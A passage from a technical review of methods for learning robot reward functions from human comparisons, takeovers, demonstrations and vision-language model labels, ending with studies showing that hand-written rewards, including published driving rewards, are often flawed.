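The interviews suggest the ratings did shift. Several people gave high marks for near misses at first, then reserved them for hits once the robot had landed the ball. A swing that earned five stars early on might earn three later. Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy. People didn't know that the robot would change its behaviour only after ten ratings. One participant rated strictly to make the robot try something different, and was disappointed when it didn't.

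Nineteen attempts is far fewer than the 2,000 evaluations in the CMA-ES calculation. The guided swing probably explains much of the difference, because the search only had to correct a movement that already nearly worked. Each attempt also took a few seconds and had an obvious result.

### Evolving the reward function itself

Large language models have made it possible to evolve the reward function instead of the policy. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, started this line of work. Earlier evolutionary searches for rewards had only adjusted numbers inside a template that somebody supplied. Eureka has GPT-4 write the whole function as a program:

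1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A fitness function scores the trained policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search has five rounds, with up to 80 training runs in total, and Ma's team ran five searches for each task. The resulting rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks. When the team removed the record of the reward's separate parts, the average score fell by 28.6 percent on the tasks where they tested this.

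This loop uses a hand-written fitness function instead of human judgement. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that anyone who can write a good fitness function could probably write a good reward too. This objection is too strong for many tasks. Eureka's fitness function for opening a cabinet only checks whether the door has moved far enough. That check is easy to write but would be a poor reward, because it gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. The objection is more convincing for driving, where there is no simple test of whether a passenger would be comfortable.

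Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic record with a person's written comments on how a humanoid robot ran. Twenty other people compared the result with the best automatic version, and a large majority preferred the robot that had learned from the comments. It ran a little more slowly, but the team judged its gait safer and more stable.

### Human judges in the evolutionary loop

REvolve uses human judgement in place of a fitness function. It keeps a population of reward programs, whereas Eureka builds only on the best one, which Hazra and colleagues regard as greedy search rather than evolution. GPT-4 creates each new program by either changing one part of an existing program or combining parts of two, with equal probability. Programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The population is divided into 13 groups that mostly evolve separately, and a new program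 survives only if it scores at least as well as its group's average.

Each of the seven generations had 16 policies and ten human evaluators. Each evaluator compared 20 pairs of videos and ticked boxes to show what they liked or disliked, for a total of 1,400 comparisons across all generations. The program turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, with every policy starting at 1,500. A win over an equally rated policy adds 16 points, and a win over one rated 200 points higher adds 24.

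New evaluators then rated the best policy from each method:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a hand-written fitness function | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a hand-written fitness function | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

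The Elo ratings imply that REvolve's policies should win 57 to 60 percent of comparisons against those of its automatic version, and 54 to 61 percent against those of Eureka with human feedback. The human judges and the evolutionary search therefore seem to have contributed about equally. Both gains are modest, and the results come from only two random seeds because the experiments required so much computation.

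Hazra and colleagues describe REvolve's 1,400 comparisons as few, because a reward model that works from video might need hundreds of thousands of examples. But Christiano's simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons of very short clips, which took less than an hour of human time. REvolve's videos lasted 30 to 40 seconds, so watching every pair once took 23 to 31 hours in total. The tasks were different, however, and REvolve also produced a reward program that an engineer can read and reuse. A car trained from scratch with the best program in an unfamiliar landscape drove for an average of 1,146 out of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 for a car trained with Eureka's reward. Both cars failed early in heavier traffic.

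*ICPL* (Yu, Tan et al., 2025) uses far fewer judgements. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six reward programs, and the user picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The programs behind those two videos go back to GPT-4. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the best of the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

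With a program answering, ICPL did better with these 49 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 15,000 on most of the nine tasks. The comparison is lopsided, though, because GPT-4 also had the task description and the environment's code. Yu and colleagues measured how much that knowledge was worth by having GPT-4 write 30 programs with no feedback at all:

| Method | Comparisons | Four-legged robot running | Robot hand turning an object |
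|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 without feedback | 0 | 9.4 | 23.9 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.0 | 25.0 |

Without any feedback, GPT-4 already outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks. The 49 comparisons improved the results usefully on the first task but only a little on the second. ICPL's low comparison count therefore mainly reflects the language model's prior knowledge of the task.

Five volunteers repeated the experiment on five of the tasks, and their feedback clearly improved on GPT-4 alone in three. Two more volunteers worked on making a humanoid robot jump like a person, a task with no obvious formula. Without feedback, GPT-4 usually produced a robot that raised one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy any test of height. In the first round, one volunteer rejected this jump and chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. Within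 a few rounds, the robot bent both knees and leaned forward before it jumped.

Seventeen of 20 other people preferred ICPL's jump to the best one made without feedback. They all compared the same two videos, so this is strong evidence about those two jumps but weak evidence about how often the method succeeds. Scoring by height would have eliminated the volunteer's first choice, which was the program that led to the better jump.

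### When every candidate needs a training run

A candidate in interactive evolution takes a few seconds to try, but a reward program can be judged only after reinforcement learning has trained a policy on it. Each generation of REvolve took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for driving and 24 hours for the other two tasks. For driving, that is four processor-hours per comparison and two weeks for the whole search. ICPL's volunteers waited several hours between rounds.

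The latest methods try to discard bad programs before training. CARD, from 2025, first checks whether a new reward ranks recorded trajectories sensibly. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, go further, for a robot that has to cross a space with up to 20 simulated pedestrians. They search in three stages:

1. Eight reward programs evolve for ten generations without any training. Each program ranks ten recorded trajectories in each of 100 scenes, and its score is how well its ranking agrees with a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions.
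2. The language model revises the programs over 16 rounds, after training a small policy on each for 8,000 steps.
3. It revises them over three more rounds, after training full policies for 10 million steps each.

This takes 24 full training runs. With unpredictable pedestrians, the robot reached its goal 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 for CARD, 86.7 for Eureka and 89.4 for a leading hand-written reward. The first two stages alone achieved 92.9 percent. The third stage mainly reduced collisions, from 5.9 to 4.5 percent, while timeouts rose from 1.4 to 2.3 percent.

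EvoNav has no human judge, who might have noticed that the robot got in people's way more. The robot collided less often than under the hand-written reward, but it spent 7.7 percent of its time in places where pedestrians were about to walk, compared with 4.2 percent. The rule in the first stage does not account for this, though pedestrians might well care about it.

The methods rely on people to very different degrees:

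| Method | What decides which programs survive | Full training runs per search | Human comparisons during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A hand-written fitness function | up to 80 | 0 |
| REvolve | Ten evaluators per generation | 112 | 1,400 |
| ICPL | One user | 30 | 49 |
| EvoNav | A simple rule, then measured performance | 24 | 0 |

EvoNav's first stage could plausibly work with human answers in place of the rule. A program that contradicts most of a person's recorded comparisons is unlikely to train a policy the person likes, and checking for such contradictions requires no training and no new questions.

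### Choosing an optimiser

Reinforcement learning works better than CMA-ES when the learned objective gives a reward for every step and the policy is a neural network, because it can learn from each step and use a gradient to adjust all the weights at once. CMA-ES uses only the rank of each complete run, so it is better suited to objectives that score only complete behaviours and to controllers that have no useful gradient, such as a set of rules with adjustable thresholds.

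The size of the covariance matrix sets a hard limit on the number of parameters, because n parameters require n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. That is 22,155 entries for the bicycle's 210 weights, but five billion for a network with 100,000 weights, which would take up about 40 gigabytes. Simpler versions adapt only the spread of each weight, so they can't learn which weights should change together. Language models have billions of weights, far too many for this method, which is one reason researchers evolve the reward program and train the policy with reinforcement learning.

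Random variation between runs can rank a worse candidate above a better one. Averaging over the best half of a generation reduces the effect of a few ranking errors. When the noise is heavier, the usual remedy is to run each candidate several times. APRIL used 11 runs per policy on the cancer problem, and at that rate a search with 2,000 candidates takes 22,000 runs.

Evolutionary search needs many attempts, which is no obstacle in a fast simulator. On a physical robot, even 2,000 attempts of ten seconds each would take five and a half hours, not counting the time to reset the robot. The search would also need new attempts whenever the expert's answers changed the objective, while a method like PEBBLE can relabel its stored steps and learn from them again. If a physical robot starts from a good demonstration and has only a few dozen parameters to tune, as in the cup-and-ball study, a person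 can guide the search directly in a few minutes without a learned objective.

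## Richer answers and prior knowledge that replace questions

Fifteen yes-or-no answers contain at most 15 bits, however well a robot chooses its questions. To learn more without more interactions, the robot can get more information from each one by letting the person explain, correct it or take over. It can also start with more prior knowledge, as language models that write reward code do. That knowledge may come from earlier human work, stored data or another model, whose mistakes the robot then inherits.

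### Several judgements from one viewing

Watching two long runs takes more time than answering a question about them, so a person who has watched them may as well answer several. It can also be hard to say which run was better overall. Suppose a robot has to move toast onto a plate. In one run it uses the spatula but drops the toast, and in the other it grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people say which run was better on each of several aspects, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating.

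The reward model takes a video and the name of an aspect as input, and fits a Bradley-Terry score to the answers on that aspect. It starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related without further training on that link. The policy then learns to imitate recorded runs, each labelled with its scores, such as speed 0.5 and hygiene −2.1. To get good behaviour, the user gives the policy high target scores. Training doesn't require anyone to decide how to weigh hygiene against speed, but someone still has to choose the target scores afterwards.

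The team tested this on a physical arm, with 20 trials per method on each task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of policy on single overall verdicts, first with the same number of pairs and then with between three and six times as many:

| Task | Demonstrations | Pairs judged by aspect | Success, by aspect | Success, one verdict, same pairs | Success, one verdict, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
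| Set a table | 100 | 325 | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Plate toast | 148 | 295 | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 239 | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 0 | 250 | 81% | 43% | 19% |

Labeling one aspect was about 1.85 times faster than giving a single verdict. The toast task had about five labels per pair, so each pair probably took 2.7 times as long as a single verdict. The larger set of 1,492 single verdicts would then have taken nearly twice as much human time as the labels by aspect, yet it produced a far worse policy. This is good evidence that the kind of answer mattered, not just the amount. The cube task is weaker evidence, because a single score cannot show which of three bowls the user wants.

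The savings depend on a lot of earlier data and training. Three of the four tasks started from at least 100 demonstrations, and both the policy and the reward model started from large pre-trained networks. The robot also had to perform 128 to 400 runs of its own. In three of the main experiments the team fixed the aspects in advance, so only the toast task, where people used 41 different labels, tested free choice of aspects.

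When the robot should learn many kinds of behaviour, a person can name what it is doing. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), the person labels a clip as running, jumping or another relevant kind, or as irrelevant. Asking which of two clips shows better running is useless if neither clip shows running. With ten equally common kinds, that happens for 81 percent of random pairs. The paper proves that the chance of a useful comparison falls in inverse proportion to the number of kinds, while the chance of a useful label stays the same. A label that names one of eight kinds can also carry three bits of information. But labels don't show which of two clips shows better running. A program gave the labels in the main experiments, so the effort for people is unknown.

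### Taking the controls

A person supervising a real robot can also take over the controls when something goes wrong. Each takeover implies that the person prefers their own action to what the robot was about to do, so the program gets a comparison without a question.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use it to fix a problem in HIL-SERL, a leading method for training robots with human takeovers. If the person rescues a run and it ends in success, HIL-SERL passes credit for the success back to every step, including the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Their method, PACT, corrects this in four steps:

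1. **Learn what progress looks like.** From 20 demonstrations of the task, a network learns to estimate how far along the robot is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Find the mistake.** After a run with a takeover, the program looks for a stretch before it in which estimated progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps.
3. **Take back the credit.** The program lowers the value it assigns to the actions in that stretch.
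4. **Adjust the policy directly.** Training pulls the policy towards the person's action and pushes it away from its own.

The correction in the third step is

ω · max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

where s is the state at the takeover and Q is the critic's estimate of an action's value. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.8 and the person's 0.6, it has the preference backwards by 0.2, and the program subtracts up to that much. The weight ω rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end, since the last actions are the likeliest cause of the takeover.

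PACT cut the average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes on five tasks with a physical arm, which ranged from pressing down a toaster handle to moving a part between pegs. The average success rate rose from 58.0 to 82.5 percent, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. Multiplying each task's share by its training time gives an average of roughly 24 minutes of human control per task, down from 40. But the operator had to watch the robot the whole time to know when to step in, so 63 minutes is the fairer measure of human effort.

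Neither figure includes the 20 demonstrations for each task (100 in all). HIL-SERL used the same number, so the demonstrations don't explain PACT's advantage, but both methods need more human input than the figures show. The correction is also crude. On the faulty stretches, HIL-SERL overestimated the eventual return by 0.06 on average, and PACT underestimated it by 0.10. Liu's team accepts that the method is better at suppressing overestimates than at finding exact values.

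Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, also treat the person's action as preferred to the robot's, but vary how much the preference counts. The weight in each state is trained towards

σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The person's action therefore counts for less once the robot has found something as good. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the weight towards zero.

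A Franka arm was trained with OHP-RL on three tasks and then tested without human help. It pressed a bell in 100 percent of trials, pushed a ball into place in 70 percent and moved a sandbag in 68 percent. The best of five other methods reached 100, 46 and 66 percent, so the clear gain was on the ball. In a further test on the sandbag, the operator only moved the arm out of danger and no longer steered it towards the goal. Success fell from 68 to 52 percent for OHP-RL and from 66 to 30 percent for SILRI, a competing method that partly imitates the operator. Treating takeovers as preferences seems to help when the person knows what is wrong but not exactly what to do instead.

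OHP-RL also starts from successful demonstrations, and its paper shows the amount of intervention only as curves, so its total human effort is hard to compare with PACT's. Both methods also need a signal that the task has succeeded, so the takeovers greatly reduce blind exploration but do not replace the reward. OHP-RL gets this signal from an image classifier, and without reinforcement learning on it, success on the bell dropped to 34 percent.

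### Why a takeover is not a comparison

It would be convenient to count every contact with the person as one interaction. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues on late takeovers shows how misleading that can be. For a simulated highway, they collected over 2,200 takeovers and about the same number of comparisons. All the methods could learn from the takeovers, and one also used the comparisons:

| Method | Distance driven | Runs ending in a crash or off the road |
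|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert's actions | 510 | 85% |
| Copy them and learn from comparisons | 513 | 83% |
| Copy them, treating states just before a takeover as bad and states outside the last 30 steps before one as good | 130 | 100% |
| Copy them and learn from when the expert took over and how late that was | 928 | 34% |

Better use of the timing helped far more here than the comparisons, which barely helped. The ranking was less clear elsewhere. At a simulated roundabout, comparisons raised task completion from 61 to 65 percent and timing raised it to 72, while at an intersection all three methods finished within two points of each other. No fixed ratio between the value of comparisons and the value of timing fits all these results. The best method also received extra information, a rating from 1 to 4 of how late each takeover was. With rougher ratings, the distance fell from 928 to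 706.

A late takeover can be less useful than a prompt one. An expert who steps in just before a crash shows how to avoid the crash, but not how to avoid the drift that led to it. Zhu's team trained a simulated humanoid on data sets of equal size in which a program took over promptly, fairly late or very late, and the returns were 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343, respectively.

Comparisons and takeovers also require different things from the person. A comparison takes a few seconds and can be made later, but it provides at most one bit of information. A takeover provides a whole sequence of movements, but it requires someone who is present, alert and able to operate the robot. PACT operators spent an average of 63 minutes per task, enough time for about 950 four-second comparisons. That is more than Christiano's team used for the backflip, though clips of a real robot might take longer to judge.

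### Starting from demonstrations or earlier tasks

Demonstrations can also come before the questions, as evidence about the objective. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses them to form the program's starting belief. Candidate weights become more probable if the demonstration scores well under them:

p(w | demonstration) ∝ p(w) · exp(β · w·y)

Here y stands for the demonstration's features and β for the demonstrator's assumed reliability. Suppose two candidate objectives are equally likely at first, one rewarding only speed and the other only distance from people. A demonstration scores 0.2 for speed and 0.9 for distance. If β is 2, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of distance. A question that decides between the two would now give 0.72 bits of information instead of 1, because the demonstration has already supplied part of the answer.

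A demonstration reduces the number of questions needed only if it shows what the person wanted. A higher β makes a good demonstration more useful and a careless one more harmful. The informed prior of Merker and colleagues is meant to correct the errors that arise when the demonstrator neglected something.

The belief can also come from other tasks. A robot that has learned to open windows and doors already has a reward model that responds to handles and hinges. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, Hejna and Sadigh use preference data from several tasks to train a reward function that adapts to a new one after a few answers. This makes sense for a manufacturer that sells thousands of similar robots, since all of them can use the earlier answers. For a single robot, the method only shifts questions from the new task to the earlier ones. It should also help less when the new task is less like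 the earlier ones.

### Ten questions and a thousand recordings

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark with ten comparisons per task. PEBBLE used 25,000 to 50,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer or sweep an object into a hole. OPRIDE scored 69 and 72 on the corresponding tasks, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

PEBBLE started with no data, while OPRIDE starts with 1,000 recorded runs of each task. The team recorded 50 runs of a hand-written program performing the task with noise added to its movements, then 950 more in which 80 percent of the actions were random. The recordings contain no rewards, but they do contain pieces of competent behaviour, so the ten answers only have to help the learning program tell which pieces to copy. The robot never practises during training.

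OPRIDE chooses its questions by disagreement about value, which includes everything that follows, and not just about the immediate reward. It trains two reward networks and a value function V for each, then picks the pair of clips with the largest

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose the first function gives clips A and B values of 10 and 4, and the second gives them 6 and 8. The first function's value is 4 higher for A and 4 lower for B, so the score is |4 − (−4)| = 8, and the answer will be evidence against one of the two functions. If the second function gave A and B values of 8 and 2, the score would be 0, because both functions would prefer A by the same margin.

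With so few answers, the reward model will be wrong in many places. OPRIDE reduces the influence of mistaken rewards far in the future by lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30 percent of steps where its value estimates vary most. This shortens the effective horizon for those steps from about 100 steps to about three.

Averaged over 24 tasks, OPRIDE scored about 61, compared with 52 for IDRL and 36 for Preference Transformer, all with ten questions. The choice of questions mattered on some tasks. On the sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 79, while the same learner scored 29 with random questions and 18 with questions chosen by ordinary disagreement.

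Ten is a good start rather than enough. On the hammering task, Yang and colleagues raised the score from 50 to 76 by asking 20 questions and to 79 by asking 30, after which it hardly changed. They also ran a useful check, training on the same recordings with every reward set to zero:

| Task | Score with no reward information | Score with ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 58 | 59 |
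| Hammering | 38 | 50 |
| Sweeping | 29 | 79 |
| Pushing a coffee cup | 8 | 59 |

Algorithms that learn from recordings tend to stay close to the recorded actions. That was apparently enough for pushing an object, where the success was mostly due to the data. In the coffee cup task, the ten answers produced nearly all of the improvement.

The paper's theoretical error bound has the same division, with one part that shrinks with the number of recordings and another that shrinks with the number of answers. More answers therefore can't make up for recordings in which nobody did anything useful. A factory may have years of recordings to draw on, but none exist for a swarm that has never performed its task.

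A program gave the ten answers. In a separate test on five Atari games, 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game, and OPRIDE again beat the other four methods. This result supports the method, but it doesn't show that ten answers are enough when people give them.

### A model in the expert's place

The other way to save a person's time is to ask somebody else. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, started a line of work in which a vision-language model answers every question. The person writes one sentence describing the goal, such as sweeping a green cube into a hole. The rest of the loop is PEBBLE with a different expert:

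1. The program picks two images at random from the robot's experience.
2. The model describes each image and compares how well they achieve the goal.
3. The model receives its own description back and answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if it sees no difference.
4. The program discards the −1 answers and fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the rest.

Wang's team used the same prompt for all seven simulated tasks, which included folding cloth and straightening a rope. Asking the model to compare images worked better than asking it for a score between 0 and 1, just as people find it easier to compare than to rate.

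A single image doesn't show motion, so *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the model the first, middle and last frame of each clip. The paper found that three frames kept enough context without making the queries too large.

A model doesn't get tired, so its questions can also be longer than a person would tolerate. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the model ranks a whole list of images. The reward model then uses the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. For the order A, B, C it is

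P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

The first factor is the chance that A comes first, and the second is the chance that B beats C for second place. A ranking of five images can carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

### How often the model is right

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten tasks, with 100 questions per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 82 percent of questions correctly on average, from 70 percent for carrying a glass of water to 91 percent for balancing a pole. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 68 percent, and Gemma 3, a smaller open model, averaged 51 percent, about the same as tossing a coin. These are all older models, so current ones may do much better.

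"Right" here means agreement with labels that the researchers constructed for each task. None of these studies establishes agreement with people. The difference matters little when judging whether a pole is upright, but a lot when judging whether a robot moves considerately.

If the errors are random, an answer that is right 82 percent of the time carries 0.32 bits, and one that is right 68 percent of the time carries 0.10. A program can make up for random errors by asking a model for more answers, which are easy to get. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, RL-VLM-F succeeded in every test of the water task even though three in ten labels for such images were wrong. More answers do not help if the errors are systematic. For opening a drawer, CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, chose the correct image only 7 percent of the time, so its choices were almost the exact reverse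 of the correct ones.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels by replacing the model with a program and flipping some of its answers. Learning slowed as accuracy fell, and below 50 percent the learned signal taught the agent to avoid the goal. The method limits the damage by keeping a true reward for success and using the model only for hints along the way. At each step it adds

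γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the learned score of a state. A loop that returns to its starting point earns no net bonus apart from discounting, so in theory the hints change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. All the runs with the real model beat training on the success reward alone, despite its mistakes. The saving is smaller too, since somebody has to supply that reward.

Some failures occur because no model could answer the question correctly from the image. For example, a fixed camera may not show whether the gripper is touching the object or is a few centimetres in front of it. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained RL-VLM-F with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, which helped only slightly. The paper suggests that ambiguous pairs may be a bigger problem than wrong answers. Its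 own method asks the model to rate one image or clip at a time.

Scoring single images also fails when the task has no final state. Chen's team built a world in which the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position should score higher than the one before it, but a full lap returns the agent to its starting point, so no set of scores can rise all the way round. They added a second network that compares the current image with an earlier one and gives +1 for progress, −1 for regress and 0 when the comparison is uncertain. This network solved the ring task. Combining it with the ordinary scores also raised the success rate in the video game Minecraft from 50 to 95 percent for milking a cow and from 29 to 52 percent for hunting one. These figures come from three training runs per task, with five test episodes each.

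A compromise is to ask the expert only about the hard cases. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label most of the pairs and checks how well the reward model fits each label. Neural networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a label that the reward model still fits badly may be wrong. The expert labels only the pairs that neither network handles reliably.

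That filter can catch a label that conflicts with the others, but it can't detect a preference that the model was never given. The model judges images against one sentence and fills in whatever the sentence leaves out with its own assumptions. If an owner wants the cups put away quietly but doesn't write that down, the robot is trained on thousands of confident labels that reflect only where the cups ended up.

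## Learned objective or hand-written reward

Writing a reward by hand requires no comparisons and no reward network, so the case for learning an objective depends on how well people write rewards. In tests, even specialists often write incorrect rewards for very small problems.

### What happens when experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to solve a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

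A simple, correct reward gives the agent 1 whenever it is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of the participants added rewards or penalties for intermediate conditions such as thirst, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy fails at the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to drink and never eat, even though each number looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step. Even a lucky trip to the food earns less per step. The agent earns 0.3 a step on the way there, 1 a step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 a step on the way back,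 once it is thirsty. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

83 percent of participants chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, and Booth's team considers this the main cause of the invalid rewards. An expert who compares whole runs doesn't have to add up rewards. Comparing short clips is riskier, because people don't reliably add up the rewards within a clip either.

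A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until the agent learns may also end up with one that works only with a particular algorithm and settings. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had used this kind of trial and error to design their latest reward. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

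Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The correlation between the rewards' rankings under the two discount factors was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a reward's rank under one was almost no help in predicting its rank under the other.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

An hour with a toy problem could make experts look worse than they are, but published rewards have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications and closely examined the rewards in ten of them. They compared the return for a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway with the return for staying parked. Of the nine rewards described in enough detail to calculate both, seven gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

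This can easily happen when a reward pays for progress. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points and a crash costs 30. Half a trip followed by a crash earns 50 − 30 = 20, and staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 100 fixes the order, since the crash now scores −50, but the reward may still tolerate too much risk. If a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash halfway, driving scores the same as parking when

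100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = ⅓. Under this reward, the car should drive even if nearly two trips in three end in a crash.

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine was meant for a racing game, where a high crash rate hardly matters.

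Low penalties are understandable, because a car that is penalised heavily for every crash while it learns to drive may learn to stay parked. The team suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the designers instead rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, which is the wrong place to be if a pedestrian steps out. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

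### Redesign takes a person's time

Writing a reward by hand also requires interactions with a person, though papers seldom count them. After each change, the designer waits for a new policy to train, watches what it does, and decides what to change next. The 2017 system collected 700 human judgements during one training run, while a designer who watches only finished policies can judge only once per run.

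Participants in Booth's study tried an average of 4.1 different rewards on a problem where training takes minutes. *RDA* (2026), which has AI models revise the reward code, describes manual tuning as slow and brittle. Automating the revisions doesn't shorten the training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is a benchmark for such programs, and one of the best methods in it trains 40 policies in a full search. Watching all 40 for one minute each would take a person as long as 600 four-second comparisons.

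*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared tuning a reward by hand with learning one from comparisons on the same task, landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features. An expert compared 148 pairs of landings, and 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates then tried to set the weights to match the expert's preferences. After each change, they could see the returns their reward gave to 15 of the pairs. They didn't train an agent, because that would have taken too long.

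Six of the practitioners also saw an alignment score, which is

(pairs ranked as the expert ranked them − pairs ranked the other way) / all pairs

when there are no ties. The team then trained agents on everyone's final weights, and on weights that a program had fitted to the 148 comparisons:

| Source of the weights | Human work | Landings on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Five practitioners, no alignment score | about 50 changes each | 20% |
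| Six practitioners, with alignment score | about 44 changes each | 63% |
| Program using the standard Bradley-Terry loss | 148 comparisons | 50% |
| Program maximising a smooth version of the alignment score | 148 comparisons | 70% |
| The task's built-in reward | not reported | 100% |

The best learned weights did significantly better than weights the practitioners tuned by hand without the score, and about as well as weights they tuned with it. The practitioners also relied on the expert's comparisons, so learning the weights from those comparisons saved a lot of tuning work here. But the built-in reward, which is also hand-written, beat everything else.

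An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), used the same score to help 11 practitioners choose between finished rewards. Adjusting eight weights from scratch is closer to what designers do in practice.

### Stability and the 2017 results

A hand-written reward stays the same while the agent trains, and in the 2017 robot experiments agents trained more steadily with a hand-written reward than with a learned one.

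With 1,400 simulated answers, the learned reward did slightly better than the true reward on these tasks. This is surprising, because a program generated the answers from the true reward, so they contained no extra information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward. For example, if a robot has to get up before it can run, a reward for speed gives no credit for getting up. A network trained on clips may learn to reward getting up too, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner.

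Human answers did better than the game's score or the program's answers on two tasks, for different reasons:

- **Ant.** The contractors' preference for standing upright helped, but the built-in reward already included a bonus for this. A designer could probably have obtained some of the same benefit by making the bonus larger.
- **Enduro.** An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it helped that people gave credit for partial progress. The resulting agent beat A3C, a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, but only equalled DQN, another algorithm trained on that score. The human answers therefore made up for A3C's poor exploration, and a different algorithm could do the same.

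The failure on Qbert seems to have come from the human answers rather than the method, since an agent trained on simulated answers learned the game.

Christiano's team also removed the penalties for large motor torques from the standard robot tasks when comparing against built-in rewards, because people can't see torques in a video. A hand-written reward can include anything a sensor measures, even if a person comparing videos couldn't see it.

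More recent results with human data are less encouraging. Muslimani and colleagues trained reward networks on ratings from six or seven people, converting them into thousands of comparisons per person. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents reached an average return of about 1,010 with the team's new loss and 990 with the usual one, compared with 2,540 with the built-in reward. Part of the gap may be because all the ratings came from an existing data set, so nobody could correct the reward as the agent's behaviour changed.

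### Checking an objective before training

Knox's team found the flaws in the driving rewards with arithmetic, without a car, a simulator or a trained policy, because each reward was a formula with a few terms. Nobody can check a neural reward network this way. An engineer can compute its scores for recorded runs, but sensible scores on those runs don't show how it will score behaviour that nobody has recorded.

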